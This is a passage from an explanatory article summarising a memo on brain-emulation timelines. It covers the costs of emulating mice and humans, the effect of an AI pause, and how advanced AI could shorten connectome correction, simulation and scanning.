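If the memo's forecast is right, an animal emulation can't be the first general intelligence, because AI companies will have built one by other means. Anyone who wanted a more powerful system would then have little reason to start from a mouse. An emulated mouse might need about 27 chips, which could instead run two or three copies of a leading AI model, at the memo's figure of 8 to 16 chips per copy. Human emulations would also be uneconomical, since the memo puts their cost at 40 to 200 times the wages of a skilled person doing the same work.

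Some risk would remain before general AI arrives, because a discovery about how the cortex learns could still speed up other systems. The animal stages matter more if AI slows down. If general AI took until the late 2040s, laboratories could have working mouse emulations for ten years or more before any machine was generally intelligent. People would then have the time and the motive to try enlarging an emulated cortex.

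A deliberate pause in AI development could have a similar effect, particularly if the rules covered the training of AI systems but not brain emulations. Much would depend on how long the pause lasted. The memo describes one that is equally likely to collapse in any month and lasts a year on average. It would have only a 37% chance of lasting a full year, and the memo estimates that a human emulation would take roughly that long even with help from advanced AI. A project that began with a mouse emulation and had to enlarge it would probably need longer.

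### How AI could shorten the stages

AI is already speeding up work on emulation. According to the memo, correcting the wiring map of a human brain by hand would take about 300 billion hours at the rate of recent work on human cortex. That is 150 million years of full-time work, so software would have to do nearly all of it. Schons expects software to take over most of this correction in the next few years, and thinks another fly connectome would then cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

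AI also writes simulation code. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a Chinese news story, contrasts the ten years Google spent mapping the fly's brain with the two days a master's student took to get the fly airborne in Minecraft using OpenAI's GPT-6. The contrast is a little unfair, since the student could start from the finished map and didn't have to show that the fly behaved like a real one. But it suggests that programming will not delay emulation for long.

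Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project, because much of the work is physical and many steps have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a mouse project would take ten years, with six spent on tracing, programming and analysis and four on growing, preparing and scanning tissue. If AI did the first kind of work 20 times as fast, the project would still take 4.3 years.

The memo goes further and asks how soon a human emulation could follow if an AI far more capable than people existed tomorrow. Its steps mostly have to happen in order:

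| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons compute and learn | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain and build the model | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The total is 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the very optimistic limit and more than a year as more realistic. Finishing the human scan in three months would take about 64,000 of the faster microscopes, four times as many as finishing it in a year.

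The largest uncertainty is in the first step. To learn how synapses change over hours and days, researchers could grow neurons, stimulate them and then destroy them to measure their chemistry. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace some experiments. Each simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though a very capable AI might find much cheaper methods.

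The AI might also find a better way to scan. The memo's author is sceptical, because a scan has to collect petabytes of detail from deep inside the brain, and existing ways of imaging a living brain are either far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre below the surface. The author admits to not having looked very hard into alternatives, so the estimate of a year is better evidence about known methods than about what a superintelligence could invent.

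The memo predicts that researchers would begin with mice even with such an AI, because they get only one chance with each human brain. They might miss an important molecule, use too low a resolution in some region, or distort the tissue when they expand it. A mouse would also show whether the rules derived from laboratory-grown neurons produce normal behaviour in a whole animal. The memo recommends at least one complete mouse brain, and probably many. Cautious researchers might add monkeys, which would lengthen the schedule.

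On this schedule, the human emulation would be ready only four to eight months after work on the first mouse began. The mouse emulation would still be a useful test of the method, but it would be too late to serve as a warning about general intelligence, because the AI that made the schedule possible would already exist.
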